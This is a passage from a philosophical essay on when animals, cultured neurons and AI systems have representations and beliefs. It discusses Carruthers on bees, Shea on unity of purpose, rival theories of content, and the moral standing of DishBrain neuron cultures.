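But bees work out where things are in relation to the hive, and probably never consider whether one possible nest site is north of another. Carruthers answers that this doesn't show they can't, since people never considered whether mountains are harder to eat than rocks until philosophers used the question as an example. The comparison is weak, because anyone can have the thought about mountains as soon as somebody mentions it, but nobody has shown that a bee could be brought to compare two nest sites.

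Carruthers gives a better account in a later paper, *Invertebrate Minds*, where he argues that each of a creature's concepts must combine with some of its others, but not necessarily with all of them. He thinks complete generality comes from the human ability to suppose things at will, as when a child pretends that a banana is a telephone. The weaker constraint is still enough to show that thoughts have parts. Shea (2022) points out that concepts also let a thinker work out what is the case when no incoming stimulus has raised the question. This is a harder test for a bee than rearranging directions.

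### Belonging to the whole animal

We say that people have beliefs, not that their visual cortices do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman challenged this way of talking, arguing that the visual system makes inferences and that inferences start from beliefs, so even the stimulation of the retina is a belief. He had trouble saying what that belief was, and suggested that we might never be able to put it into words. Stich's simpler response is that if the visual system makes inferences, then states other than beliefs can take part in inference.

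In *Representationalism and Rationality*, Bielecka and Miłkowski defend realism about content for both whole agents and their parts, arguing that we can't learn from our mistakes without misrepresenting something. Their argument allows that your eyes can misrepresent something even when you don't.

Honeybees show what it might look like for a representation to belong to the whole animal. In one experiment, bees found strong sugar solution on a boat in the middle of a lake and danced to advertise it. The bees that watched did not fly to the boat, although many flew to an equally distant site on the shore. When the experimenters moved the boat closer to the far shore, more of the bees went. They seem to have checked the dance against what they knew of the area. By contrast, the Australian digger wasp builds a tower with a bell on top to protect her eggs, and each stage sets off the next. If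 someone buries the tower after she has started on the bell, she carries on, and the bell ends up useless on the ground. Her perceptions guide each step, but Carruthers finds no sign of a belief about what the tower is for.

This condition may add little to the earlier ones. If an animal can use a state for many purposes and weigh it against other things it has learned, that mostly settles whether the state belongs to the animal or only to a part of it.

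### Unity of purpose

To take Dennett's intentional stance is to ascribe beliefs and desires as a set that makes sense of a creature's behaviour. Realists usually ask about one state at a time, so whether the toad's prey detectors represent anything does not depend on what its other cells do. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), a paper about AI systems, Shea argues that this approach omits something when the question is whether a system is an agent. Realist accounts of AI agency tend to require that a system represent goals and calculate how to reach them. Shea adds that its goals should fit together to some extent, and that it should have mechanisms to keep them in balance.

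In *Representation and Agency*, Shea illustrates why unity of purpose matters with a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he put food first at one moment and his reputation first at the next, he would undermine both goals, however cleverly he pursued each. The danger grows as planning becomes more complex. Shea accepts that people are often quite incoherent, so unity of purpose is a matter of degree.

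Little in this argument depends on the system being artificial. Shea's example is a human, and he points out that biologists assume a similar unity when they treat an organism's evolved traits as if a rational agent had chosen them. The toad may have a simple mechanism of this kind, since its pretectal region stops it from treating every moving object as prey. The cultured neurons that played Pong had only one task, so there were no competing goals to balance.

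Sprevak and Fallon suggest that realists might learn from this to ascribe representations to agents "en bloc", as Dennett does. The lesson applies only to agents. Shea says that realists do not need coherence to ascribe a representation, so the toad's cells could represent prey even if the toad's goals were incoherent. But if only agents have beliefs, a recording from one group of cells can't show that an animal believes something. We would also need to know what the animal wants and how it settles conflicts between its goals.

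### A person, a toad and a culture

The main theories of content give different verdicts on the same three cases.

| | Person who thinks there is food in the fridge | Toad that turns towards a black strip | Cultured neurons that play Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleosemanticist | Has a belief whose content depends on functions that come from selection or learning | Has a state with content, though theorists disagree about whether it is wrong | Represent the ball only if learning gave their activity a function, perhaps for one session |
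| Deflationist | Has real internal causes of behaviour, which we label with a "that" clause | Has a real mechanism; whether to call the response an error depends on what we want to explain | Have activity that really varies with the ball; "ball" is the experimenters' label |
| Enactivist | Has a true or false belief, thanks to language and shared practices | Aims at prey and misses, but nothing in it is false | Have no content, and may not even aim at the ball |

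On all three views, we can say that the person believes something without saying that the toad does. Teleosemantics attributes content to the toad's cells, but to attribute a belief to the toad, a teleosemanticist would still have to show that the toad uses the cells' state widely and revises it.

The deflationist might question the order of the inquiry. Stich suggested that a state represents that *p* if it resembles the belief that *p* in some interesting respect, and that the project at hand determines how much resemblance is enough. On that view, belief is the standard case, and we call a cell's firing a representation because it is a little like a belief. We could not explain belief, then, by adding conditions to representation. But Stich's proposal needs a separate account of what gives beliefs their content, and he left that for another work.

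The rat that avoided the dark room raises the scaling-up problem again for enactivists. They hold that nothing in the rat is true or false, yet the rat combined two pieces of information in a way that looks very much like reasoning from beliefs.

### Moral standing

Sentience here means the capacity to have feelings such as pain and pleasure. Having representations does not show that something is sentient. People with blindsight use visual information without any experience of seeing, and Stich's subdoxastic states guide us without our feeling anything. On liberal theories, bacteria also have representations.

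Beliefs may be better evidence of consciousness than representations are, but that depends on what a belief requires. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* asks whether a creature with no capacity for consciousness could still have beliefs. If it could, showing that a bee has beliefs does not show that it feels anything. If it could not, a bee with beliefs must be capable of consciousness, but the behavioural tests are not enough to show that it has them.

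Carruthers notes that some people who take morphine say their pain feels the same but they no longer mind it, and we then have no reason to feel sorry for them. He concludes that what matters for sympathy is frustrated desire rather than feeling, so a creature is a possible object of sympathy if it has beliefs and desires. He thinks that honeybees have them, and so do jumping spiders, which look over the possible routes to their prey and choose one without a gap before they set out. He denies that this obliges us to sympathise with them, and compares a judge who may feel nothing for a convicted murderer. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the murderer is guilty and the bee is not. Utilitarians, who give weight to frustrated desires wherever they occur, will find it hard to accept his view that sympathy is optional.

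Ethicists writing about neuron cultures have concentrated on consciousness. In *Playing Brains*, Stephen Milford, David Shaw and Georg Starke report the philosopher Andrea Lavazza's view that even an inferior form of consciousness in human brain tissue would be grounds for moral status. Another philosopher, Joshua Shepherd, holds that consciousness matters because of the experiences it makes possible, and may have no value in itself.

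Milford, Shaw and Starke find no clear evidence that DishBrain suffers. It has about a million neurons, compared with almost a hundred billion in a human brain. But DishBrain's makers used the free energy principle to explain how it learns, and according to one theory of consciousness based on that principle, growing uncertainty is unpleasant and reducing it is pleasant. If that theory is right, a more complex culture might suffer, and the random pulses after each miss would be an obvious source of distress. The makers need not accept the theory, however, because the free energy principle alone does not imply it.

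The three ethicists also apply the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. A system must be conscious, have a model of itself, have preferences that can be thwarted, and be unable to distance itself from the bad state that results. They think it not entirely unreasonable to consider whether DishBrain has a rudimentary model of itself, because it adapts to its surroundings. This is a weak reason, because *E. coli* also adapts to its surroundings.

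Metzinger has called for a global moratorium on research that might create artificial suffering. Some critics say this goes too far, while others want broader protection because even systems without sentience might deserve moral standing. Kagan and his colleagues oppose a precautionary approach. They distinguish responding to stimuli from being conscious, and argue that a ban could itself be unethical because the research may have great benefits. Milford, Shaw and Starke think a moratorium on all such work may go too far, but they want strict limits on the number and type of neurons, how the cultures are used and how long experiments last. They argue that larger cultures might feel something, which would be a reason for limits even if nothing in the present ones represents a ball.
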